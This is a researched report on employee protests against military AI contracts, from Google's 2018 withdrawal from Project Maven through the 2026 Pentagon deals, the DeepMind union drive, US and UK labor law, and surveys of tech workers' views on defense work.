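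Greene announced the decision at the cloud division's weekly meeting the next morning. She told staff "there will be no follow-on to Maven," the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. Google would keep working on the project until the contract ended in March 2019. It did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts, according to people who spoke to The Intercept (2018).

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on June 7. Most of the document consists of seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and the part that bears on defense work is a list of four kinds of AI that Google said it would not design or deploy:

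- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would accept a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it;
- weapons, and any other technology meant or used mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance tools that break "internationally accepted norms" in how they collect or use information;
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

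Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. He thus rejected the second demand in the staff's letter, that Google give up warfare technology altogether. Google did not fully meet the first demand either, because it let the contract run for another nine months.

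The principles might not have barred Maven itself. Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to analyze video, and that people decided what to do with the results. A critic could have answered that finding a target for a drone strike directly facilitates injury. In Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*, Peter Asaro, who co-wrote the academics' letter, called the weapons pledge "really strong" but asked of the surveillance clause, "Who and what dictates the norm?" Pichai did not say how anyone would hold Google to the principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its website.

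### Why Google gave way

Three people told Gizmodo that Greene said on June 1 that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She added that Google had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Business Standard reported that Google hoped to head off an employee rebellion. The two reports are not independent, since both rely on people who knew about the same meeting. "Backlash" could mean the reaction of the staff, the press or both.

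The number of signatures cannot fully explain Google's decision. The almost 4,000 people who signed were less than 5 percent of the 85,000 employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet. More than three-quarters of them had signed by early April, and Google defended the contract for another eight weeks. Kim recalled that some organizers were getting discouraged by the time Greene gave in, and that the decision was a huge surprise. If the count had been decisive, Google should have acted while it was rising fastest. The letter did make it hard to dismiss the objections as those of a few activists, and it gave reporters a story they could follow for months.

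Press coverage fits the timing better, since Greene spoke the day after The Intercept published the emails. Google's managers had feared bad press from the beginning. In September 2017 Li warned colleagues that the contract would be "red meat to the media" and that the company should protect its image. But Google had been promising a policy on military AI since March and published its principles only a week after the leak, so the leak probably affected the date of the announcement more than the decision. A dated record of when the executives decided would settle this.

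The influence of the press is hard to separate fully from that of the staff, because each kept the other going. Reporters learned about Maven from people inside Google, and employees learned from reporters things their managers had not told them. Kim says an April article in Defense One, a military news site, landed "like a bombshell" because it linked Maven to JEDI.

Google also had reasons to worry about losing AI researchers, who were scarce and had plenty of other offers. Some of the first objectors worked at Google Brain and DeepMind, and one of Alphabet's AI laboratories had distanced itself from Maven. But only about a dozen people resigned, and Gizmodo did not say how many of them worked on AI. Google could also have kept its current staff and still had trouble recruiting graduates. The letter's signers raised this concern, and the employee who could no longer recommend Google to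 others described the same problem, but neither is evidence that executives acted on it. The best evidence would be Google's own records from that spring of how many researchers threatened to leave and how many candidates refused offers. Even if neither number had risen, the fear of losing talent could still have influenced executives.

Google lost little revenue by giving up Maven. The contract was worth $15 million over 18 months, or $10 million a year, which was less than a hundredth of one percent of Alphabet's revenue. Google's hope of earning much more should have made it hold on to the contract, which suggests that the pressure to leave was considerable. However, Google could leave Maven without giving up that hope, and it was still pursuing JEDI on the day Greene spoke. The contract's small size explains why Google could afford to give it up, but not why it wanted to. Judging how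 much the size mattered would require a similarly strong protest against a contract that Google could not easily do without.

The evidence that executives had moral doubts is weak. Li's emails were about publicity, and Greene defended Maven to staff for months. Google's leaders would probably have stopped the work if they had decided it was wrong, but the company continued until March 2019. The principles suggest that its leaders wanted some limit on weapons, but they wrote them under pressure and left room for a good deal of military business. Minutes or private messages from before the protest would be better evidence than anything they said afterward.

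Google most likely gave up Project Maven because an argument inside the company had become a continuing public embarrassment, and it could end that embarrassment by letting a small contract lapse. The months of organizing mattered because they kept the argument going. Google did not have to decide on a renewal until closer to March 2019, but it announced its decision nine months early, which suggests that it wanted the protest to stop. Fear of losing talent may have added to the hurry.

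### JEDI and the military work that remained

Google withdrew from the JEDI competition on October 8, 2018, citing its new AI Principles and the certifications it lacked. According to Firstpost, Google was cleared to handle data only at a "moderate" level of security, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearance. Google also disliked the Pentagon's plan to choose a single winner. Silicon Republic's *No return to JEDI as Google walks away* reported that Google said it would have offered "a compelling solution for portions" of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers. That suggests Google was not refusing the work on principle. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that the Maven protest made Google drop out, although the protest probably made a long fight for JEDI less attractive.

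Google also kept a small connection with Maven. In March 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, emailed staff that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the drone video work and run some of it on ordinary Google Cloud servers, without Google's AI services. Google's ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement, according to The Intercept (2019). Walker wrote that Google was still exploring military work in areas such as cybersecurity and health care, much as the principles allowed.

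### Maven without Google

Cukor turned to Palantir for the map display he had wanted from Google. By Manson's account, he called Aki Jain, one of Palantir's early engineers, and then flew out to make his case. The company hesitated because it wanted to analyze the data as well as display it. It then developed a pilot over about six months, in competition with others that mostly did not last. Some people accused Cukor of favoring Palantir, which he strongly denies, and Manson understands that nobody upheld the complaints. Palantir earned little from Maven at first but gained a better position inside the Pentagon.

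The pilot became Maven Smart System, a platform that gathers intelligence from more than 150 data feeds and helps commanders choose targets and match them with weapons. More than fifty companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, contribute to it. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that Palantir had won a five-year contract that year to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in particular regions or fields. NATO began using a version in the spring of 2025.

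The war with Iran in 2026 greatly increased Maven's use. A senior Pentagon official said at a conference that the platform had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had since raised it to 5,000. That is a claim about capacity, and the actual pace in Iran was far lower. Manson cautions that AI was not necessarily responsible for the speed of the campaign.

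Besides targeting, the Pentagon now uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Stanley said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to more than $1 billion in 2025. Although that is only a maximum, it makes the forecast in Black's email look less extravagant than it did in 2018.

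### Did the refusal make a difference?

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) recalled that defense officials had complained that Google would not support American national security while it continued to do business in China. Bloomberg also judged that the break had set back the Pentagon's work on military AI. Cukor had a commercial worry about China, that young AI companies would look for customers there. He wanted defense spending to tie them to the United States, and Google's departure hurt that plan. Critics also commonly say that the protest achieved nothing, because Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft did the work anyway.

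These complaints conflict. If other companies could do the work just as well, Google's departure did little to hurt the military or help China. If it caused a serious delay, then the protesters did affect what the Pentagon could do. Most plausibly, it caused a moderate delay. Cukor found a new supplier quickly, but he lost the company he had most wanted, and the software remained unreliable for years. It had also been unreliable before Google left, so the protesters were not responsible for all of that time. By 2026 American forces were using Maven on a larger scale than they had ever attempted, which makes it hard to argue that Google's decision gave China a lasting advantage.

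Kim answered the argument that someone else would build the software by saying that workers who refuse at one company make it easier for workers elsewhere to do the same. Apple has declined to join this kind of work, according to Manson, but that may have nothing to do with Google's protest. Amazon and Microsoft kept working on Maven, and Google has since returned to defense work, so the refusal did not spread as Kim had hoped. Kim also rejected the appeal to American national security. Google employed people from all over the world, including from places where the US military had done great damage, and they did not see why an American interest should settle the matter.

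The letter's signers wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." On this view, a company is responsible for what it builds even if a competitor would build the same thing, so the signers could object to Google's work even if Maven continued without it. The Stanford students who opposed secret research in 1969 could have made the same argument when the research moved a couple of miles away. The position is consistent, but it does not protect the people under the drones if another company's software is just as good.

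The protesters were closer to the truth about Maven's purpose than Google's public statements were. Greene had assured staff that its purpose was strictly non-offensive, but Manson later found that its leaders had wanted it for targeting all along. She found that people had once made decisions at six points in the military's targeting process. With Maven Smart System, computers had taken over at three of them and a person only supervised at another. A human commander still made the final decision to strike.

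## Why have most employee protests since 2018 won less?

Kim, the Project Maven organizer, believed that workers who refuse at one company make refusal easier at the next. Microsoft employees were the first to test this. In November 2018 the Army agreed to pay Microsoft up to $479 million to adapt HoloLens, a headset that lays computer images over the wearer's view, for training and combat. In February 2019 dozens of employees, and soon more than 100, signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and set up an outside ethics board to enforce that policy. Some had worked on HoloLens believing it would help people design buildings and cars. Microsoft had already told staff that anyone with ethical objections could ask to move to another team. The signers replied that this was little help to people who did not know what their work was for.

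Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told CNN within days that the company was "not going to withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". Microsoft kept the program until Anduril took it over, and technical problems hurt the program far more than the letter did.

Since Maven, no employee protest appears to have made a large American technology company drop a Pentagon contract, though some have had smaller effects. The failures don't all have the same cause.

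### Project Nimbus and the dismissals

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down the service or denying it to particular government bodies. That October more than 90 Google workers and more than 300 at Amazon signed a letter in the Guardian asking their employers to pull out and cut ties with the Israeli military. They stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Neither company pulled out.

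The campaign grew after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. On April 16, 2024, members of No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, by the organizers' count, about 50 in all. The organizers said some of the 50 had only been standing nearby, while Google said all of them had taken part in the disruption. Sundar Pichai told staff the company was not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". The Maven organizers had not occupied offices, so the two campaigns differed in their tactics as well as in how patient managers were.

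Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work. But in 2022 The Intercept published leaked training materials showing that the Israeli government, including its defense ministry, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. The leak did not lead Google to change its position or the contract.

In 2024, nearly 200 staff at DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, also signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, according to TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop AI Military Contracts* (2024). They asked for a review of how military customers were using DeepMind's technology and for a new governance body. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

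### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

Hossam Nasr, a Microsoft engineer, helped start No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign named after the company's cloud service. In October 2024 he organized a vigil on Microsoft's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza. According to *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, an article in the magazine In These Times, he says the company fired him by phone the next day. In May 2025 Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

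That August the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Their evidence included leaked company documents and interviews with people inside Microsoft. Later that month, protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired at least four employees. On September 25 Smith announced that Microsoft had stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defense ministry, saying the company did not help anyone carry out mass surveillance of civilians.

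This was much less than the campaigners wanted, since Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military. Smith thanked the Guardian and gave the protesters no credit. Still, employees had kept raising the issue for a year, and insiders had supplied some of the evidence. Microsoft's terms of service also helped because they already prohibited mass surveillance, so Smith could enforce an existing rule without accepting the protesters' broader objection to working for the Israeli military.

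### The letters of 2026

The protests of 2026 were about AI models. In February, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to accept any lawful use of Claude, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged both companies to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for lethal targeting without human control, uses that Anthropic was also refusing to allow. Nearly 900 people signed (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

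In March more than 30 OpenAI and DeepMind employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuits against the government, which had declared the company a supply chain risk. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. They signed in a personal capacity and asked nothing of their own employers, which may explain why someone as senior as Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was able to join them.

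Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to persuade Dean to do more. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed Turner's petition asking Dean to resist an unrestricted Pentagon deal, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner's summary of the campaign, posted under the name turntrout. Dean was Google's thirtieth employee and one of the leaders of its Gemini models, and Turner believed someone that important could stop the deal by threatening to resign. Turner also wrote 25 pages of alternative contract terms and oversight rules for Google to offer the Pentagon. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer.

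On April 27 more than 600 Google employees publicly called on Pichai to reject the agreement. Google signed it hours later, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan. Google's managers wrote in a memo to staff that the company "proudly" worked with the American military and would continue to.

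### Four resignations

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over its Pentagon deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". In June a Google director left over the company's Pentagon contracts and accused management of having lost its moral compass, according to Collins's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). Turner's resignation became public on July 15, according to an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

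The fourth, Sofia Liguori, was a DeepMind research engineer in London who used AI to route electricity more efficiently. She learned about Nimbus after joining in 2023. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about it in internal channels, and she says the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide", citing a rule against aggressive language. She stopped working in April 2026 when the Pentagon deal became public, used up her sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on October 20. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her objection to what Google was already selling with the fears of other AI researchers, who were quitting because they thought AI might turn on humanity.

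These departures were spread over eight months and two companies, whereas about a dozen people had left Google over Maven by mid-May 2018. Each of the later resignations may have embarrassed the employer for a few days, but the people who left could no longer organize from inside. Liguori told Breese that she saw value in staying to fight, but that the strain had become too great.

Dean left Google in August. That month, Turner added a note to the full version of *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), welcoming the departure but acknowledging that nothing public connected it with the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) attributes DeepMind's troubles that summer to stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout. Dean doesn't seem to have threatened to leave over the contract, at least in public, so nobody knows how Google would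 have responded to such a threat from one of its most valuable people.

### What protest did change

OpenAI made some concessions after its agreement set off staff protests, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and Kalinowski's resignation. Sam Altman apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google's later agreement drew less public and internal debate, though two outside experts told Nolan that it seemed to restrict the government less than OpenAI's did. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, was disappointed that there had been less debate.

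The comparison suggests that louder protest can win better terms, but it covers only two cases, and OpenAI has published only part of its contract. Altman may also have worried more about customers than about employees, since consumers can cancel ChatGPT in a minute and some evidently did.

Liguori's resignation led to a clearer concession. She published a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that barred researchers from criticizing the company for life. Other researchers then complained that it could silence warnings about AI risks, and Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In early November an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. By December it planned to amend existing contracts as well, according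 to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

Google gave up little by doing this. British law already protects many whistleblowers whatever their contracts say, and suing a former employee over criticism of weapons work would have drawn more attention to the criticism. But the change could matter for later protests, because a researcher who resigns can now explain why without expecting a lawsuit.

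### Testing the explanations

Current and former Google employees most often blame the job market. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened workers, and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers altogether. But Microsoft's headset letter and the first Nimbus letter failed in 2019 and 2021, when technology companies were hiring heavily, and the large layoffs began only in late 2022. The explanation is also weak for DeepMind, which has not had layoffs in years and whose personnel department worries about people leaving, according to the employees Steinhorn interviewed. Those employees support the union, so they may overstate how hard they are to replace. Even so, AI researchers had some of the strongest bargaining positions in the industry, and Google turned them down too.

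Signature counts show how much smaller the military protests at Google have become.

| Date | What the signers wanted | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | Cancel Project Maven | Nearly 4,000 |
| October 2021 | Leave Project Nimbus (Google signers only) | More than 90 |
| 2024 | Drop military contracts (DeepMind) | Nearly 200 |
| February–March 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing (Google and OpenAI together) | Nearly 900 |
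| April–May 2026 | Reject the classified Pentagon deal | About 600, later about 1,000 |
| July 2026 | Protect staff from layoffs | 4,500 |

Alphabet had also more than doubled its workforce since the Maven letter, to about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so the share of employees who signed fell from nearly 5 percent to about half a percent.

The drop may be partly due to changes in how Google's staff can talk to each other. Laura Nolan said the company learned from Maven to crack down on internal communication, and that it closed many mailing lists and the internal social network where the Maven protest began. This explanation has limits, because an organization with union support could evidently still reach thousands of Google workers. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reported that union leaders collected that many signatures for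 the July petition, less than three months after the Pentagon letter. However, the petition was about the workers' own jobs, while the Pentagon letter asked them to take a risk on behalf of strangers. The petition's organizers may also have had more time.

Secrecy probably did more to keep the April letter small. Some of Google's staff did not know that the company was negotiating with the Pentagon, and Google never announced the deal internally. Turner, who had spent two months trying to stop it, learned from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. that it had been signed, according to Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*. Secrecy will also make it harder to revive the protest. The Maven campaign drew on leaked emails and on details of what Google's engineers were doing for drone analysts, but the Pentagon will use Gemini on classified networks, where Google's staff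 mostly can't see what it does.

Google had also kept quiet about Maven, but its staff still won, partly because managers could let that contract run out. The Nimbus contract barred Google and Amazon from shutting off the service, so they could not have ended it quietly.

Firings can't explain the earliest defeat, since Microsoft doesn't seem to have fired anyone over the headset letter. Firings have probably made sit-ins rarer at Google, but they did not end the campaign at Microsoft, which fired protesters in August 2025 and cut off services to Unit 8200 a month later.

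The contracts have also grown. The five largest that American military and intelligence agencies gave to big technology companies between 2019 and 2022 came to more than $62 billion, according to a report by Roberto González cited by In These Times. If that total uses the contracts' maximum values, as such totals often do, the companies received much less. A single contract was still small compared with a company's total sales. Even if Microsoft had earned all $479 million from the headset in one year, that would have been less than half a percent of its revenue, and the same is true of Google and the full value of Nimbus. Executives were probably thinking more about the business that might follow. Google had the same hopes in 2018, but it could give up Maven and still bid for other military work. Backing out of Nimbus would have shown every government customer that Google might cut it off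 under pressure.

In 2026 Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. Amazon and Microsoft had been ready to work on Maven in 2018 too, and Google left anyway. But by 2026 the penalty for refusing had grown. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google's managers could now argue that rejecting the terms might endanger the rest of the business, which they could not have argued about Maven.

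In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher who supports the union says that employees never had much direct power, and that protest worked by making a project more trouble than it was worth. The record since 2018 fits this view quite well. Microsoft stopped providing some services to one unit, and Google gave up a contract clause that it would have been embarrassed to enforce. Protesters lost when their demands would have meant losing a major customer or giving up a new line of business. The job market, secrecy and dismissals made it harder for employees to cause trouble over a contract, while the government's treatment of Anthropic made it riskier for companies to give in to them.

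### What the law protects

American law gives these protesters less protection than many of them probably assume. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 does apply to private companies, and it protects employees, even those without a union, when they act together for "mutual aid or protection". In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that it protected seven machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing workshop. The act generally doesn't cover supervisors and managers, so a Google director would probably have no claim.

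Opponents of defense work mostly object to what a customer does with the product, but the Act covers employees' interests as employees. In 1978 the Supreme Court read "mutual aid or protection" broadly enough to cover some political causes, such as the minimum wage, but said that the link to workers' interests could become too weak to count. A letter asking Google to stop working for the Pentagon is probably not protected. A letter asking for the right to refuse military projects, or to know what one's code is for, has a better chance because it concerns the signers' own work.

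Employees can also lose legal protection because of how they protest. In 1939 the Court ruled that a company could fire workers who had seized its buildings, even though the company itself had broken labor law. In 1953 it upheld the firing of television technicians who, during a pay dispute, handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programs without mentioning the dispute. An employee who publicly condemns the company's products takes a similar risk. The people Google dismissed in 2024 took their case to the National Labor Relations Board, arguing that their protest had been peaceful and had concerned their working conditions. That was the right argument under the Act, but the sit-ins made it harder to make. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, so they offer little help to employees who object to a contract for lawful uses.

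A union would not remove all these limits. American employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but they can usually refuse to discuss which customers they serve, and a union cannot legally hold up a contract to force the subject. Redwine and Tan (2026), in *The Perils of Delayed Conflict*, an excerpt from their book *Against Tech Oligarchy*, see a deeper problem in the usual way of forming a union, in which organizers tell workers to win official recognition first and fight about their grievances later. Winning recognition at a large technology company can take years, and the contract that follows usually forbids strikes for its term, typically three or four years. Redwine and Tan, who have organized in the industry, think workers should start with small fights that teach them how to win larger ones. They see recognition as a useful tool that workers should put aside when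 it holds them back.

The Maven campaign supports this argument, since it had no union and began with small groups that each ran their own project. The Nimbus sit-ins fit it less well. Those workers also did not wait for union recognition, but about 50 people lost their jobs and the contract did not change. Open conflict seems to need many sympathetic colleagues, and Google's organizers had far fewer in 2024 than in 2018.

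### The union drive at DeepMind

Only 3.7 percent of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10 percent of all workers, according to Steinhorn. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* reports that interest in unions has grown recently because of AI and immigration enforcement. Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager in Oakland, kept politics out of the office until the war in Gaza and now organizes for the Tech Workers Coalition, the labor group that petitioned against Maven in 2018.

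The most advanced effort is in London, where DeepMind staff asked Google in May 2026 to recognize two British unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. The Communication Workers Union said that 98 percent of its DeepMind members who voted supported the bid, but Google pointed out that the staff as a whole had not voted. The union members wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. They also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

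Talks over voluntary recognition went badly, and on November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union complained that Google had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith. That report puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, and Steinhorn puts it at 1,200. As of December 1 the organizers expected a vote soon and hoped that more than half of the office would take part. Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) reports that Google had also begun letting another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, because a new law gives unions access to workplaces.

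Winning recognition might give the unions little influence over military work. Google argues that staff could bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays, not over which contracts the company takes. It has a good legal case, because when British authorities force an employer to recognize a union, the employer has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more. British law also protects strikes only when the dispute is mainly about matters such as working conditions or who does which tasks.

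The unions' strongest leverage is therefore the kind Turner wanted Dean to use. Gemini needs constant work from people who are hard to replace, and Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand a strike, though she did not think one was close. A strike to end the Pentagon contract would be legally risky. The right to refuse a project is much closer to an ordinary working condition, and Google could grant it without losing the Pentagon as a customer.

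## What do tech workers think about defense work?

Only a small minority of staff signed letters or resigned over defense work, so their actions don't show what the rest think. Researchers ran three substantial surveys of tech workers between 2019 and 2021, and in each the answers depended heavily on how the military wanted to use the work.

The most direct survey on this question came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Between March and May 2020, its researchers emailed about 4,000 people who listed AI skills on LinkedIn and worked for AI companies in six American metropolitan areas. Only 160 replied, or 4 percent. The main question was whether they felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project that the Defense Department funded. Of the 140 who answered, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent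 neutral and fewer than a quarter negative (Aiken, Kagan and Page 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*). The title quotes two replies, one giving the best reason to take such work and the other the best reason to refuse it. CSET reported that only 7 percent felt extremely negative. That is about six people, because only 90 saw the version of the question that offered this answer.

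RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the government, surveyed a larger group for *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022. Between December 2020 and April 2021, it heard from 1,178 people: software engineers at three big Silicon Valley companies, engineers at defense contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments. The response rate was 1.1 percent. Respondents rated how comfortable they were with different ways the military might use AI. The researchers varied the distance from the battlefield, the amount of destruction and the degree of human oversight, according to the summary in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, posted by UNDEF, an Argentine defense university.

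The oldest of the three surveys had the best response rate, 17 percent. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of machine learning researchers who had published at either of the field's two leading conferences. It went to 3,030 people in September and October 2019, about 15 months after Google said it would leave Project Maven, and 524 answered. Four in five respondents worked at universities, though some of those also had jobs in industry, and only a little over half worked in North America.

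These surveys measured different things. CSET asked people what they would do themselves, RAND asked how they felt about the military using a technology, and Zhang and colleagues asked whether they supported other researchers working on it. An engineer could be comfortable with the Army using AI to manage its supplies and still not want to build the software.

### How the answers change with the task

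| Task | Survey | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting extreme weather for US disaster relief | Aiken and colleagues | 86% willing to work on it |
| The same for global disaster relief, with allies | Aiken and colleagues | 81% willing |
| Augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers in battle | Aiken and colleagues | 42% willing |
| Military storage and transport | Zhang and colleagues | 6% strongly opposed |
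| Surveillance technology for intelligence agencies | Zhang and colleagues | 20% strongly opposed |
| Weapons that choose targets and fire on their own | Zhang and colleagues | 58% strongly opposed |
| Lethal force without human supervision | RAND | 71% uncomfortable |

CSET's figures come from an experiment in which researchers told each person that their employer was considering bidding for a contract, then gave them one of five descriptions of it at random. The differences in willingness therefore probably come from the tasks and not from the people. The battlefield contract was for soldiers' headsets, much like the product that Microsoft's employees had protested against a year earlier. But the groups were tiny. Only 19 people read the description that mentioned American combat efforts, and eight of them were willing to do the work. With so few people, the true figure among similar workers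 could easily be anywhere from 23 to 64 percent. The gap between battlefield and humanitarian work is more trustworthy than either percentage, since Aiken and colleagues also found it in average willingness, at a 99 percent confidence level.

Respondents were also less willing to work on the Pentagon's back-office operations than on disaster relief. Office software is unlikely to hurt anyone, so fear of doing harm can't fully explain the difference. Some people may have found the work dull, and refusing a dull project for the Pentagon looks the same in a survey as refusing it on principle.

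Zhang and colleagues measured researchers' views on a scale from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support). The average was 0.5 for logistics, −0.3 for surveillance and −1.3 for autonomous weapons. Researchers on average only slightly opposed the surveillance work, which Zhang and colleagues described as helping intelligence agencies analyze more images, video, sound and text. That is close to what the Pentagon now wants from language models.

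RAND found a similar divide. About a third of the engineers at the Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, while respondents generally were comfortable with uses such as auditing payments or planning supplies. The 71 percent figure applies to lethal force that no person supervises. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the two American surveys, reports that AI recommending a strike for a human to approve also caused significant concern.

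These answers are hard to apply to the contracts AI companies have signed since. A contract that allows any lawful use covers both payroll and targeting, so someone who would help with one but not the other can't easily say whether they support it.

### The reasons people gave

CSET asked respondents to write down the most convincing reason to do defense work and the most convincing reason to refuse it. About 65 percent mentioned doing good, most often for the country, as a reason to do it, and 59 percent gave the risk of doing harm as the best reason to refuse. When respondents chose from a list of benefits instead, the most popular choice was interesting problems. Aiken and colleagues suspect that their list left out some ways of doing good, but people may also think of noble reasons first and recognize the practical ones when they see them.

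Rivalry with other countries, which Pentagon officials often cite when they appeal to engineers, mostly persuaded people who already liked the idea of defense work. Forty percent of those who felt positive about the work said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9 percent (about three of 33) of those who felt negative. The negative group cared more about non-combat uses. *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards, 2022) reported that more than three-quarters of each group RAND surveyed regarded China and Russia as serious threats, and nearly 90 percent thought force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. Engineers can therefore agree with the Pentagon about foreign threats and still not trust it with a particular tool.

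The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and CSET gave its survey respondents a link to them. More than half said the principles did not change their willingness to do defense work, and almost all the others said the principles made them more willing.

### Who is asked

In 2019 BuzzFeed News reported a survey of technology workers in which 59 percent agreed that tech companies should work with the government on military projects. That autumn 59 percent of the machine learning researchers in a study by Zhang and colleagues supported Google's decision to leave Maven, and only 9 percent opposed it. The respondents differed, since few university researchers depend on military customers for their jobs and many of the researchers in the study worked outside the United States. The questions also differed. Someone could easily agree with both statements, and the Maven question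 mentioned the ethical concerns of Google's employees but gave no argument for the project. Aiken and colleagues, who cite the BuzzFeed survey, note that little information is available about how it chose its respondents.

Experience also seems to matter. In CSET's survey, people who had worked for an organization with Pentagon funding were more positive than people who had not, especially if they had worked on the funded project themselves. Familiarity may have reassured them, but people who dislike military work also tend to avoid such jobs. The Silicon Valley engineers in RAND's survey were also much less likely to have served in the armed forces than the defense contractors' engineers (less than 2 percent, compared with almost 20 percent).

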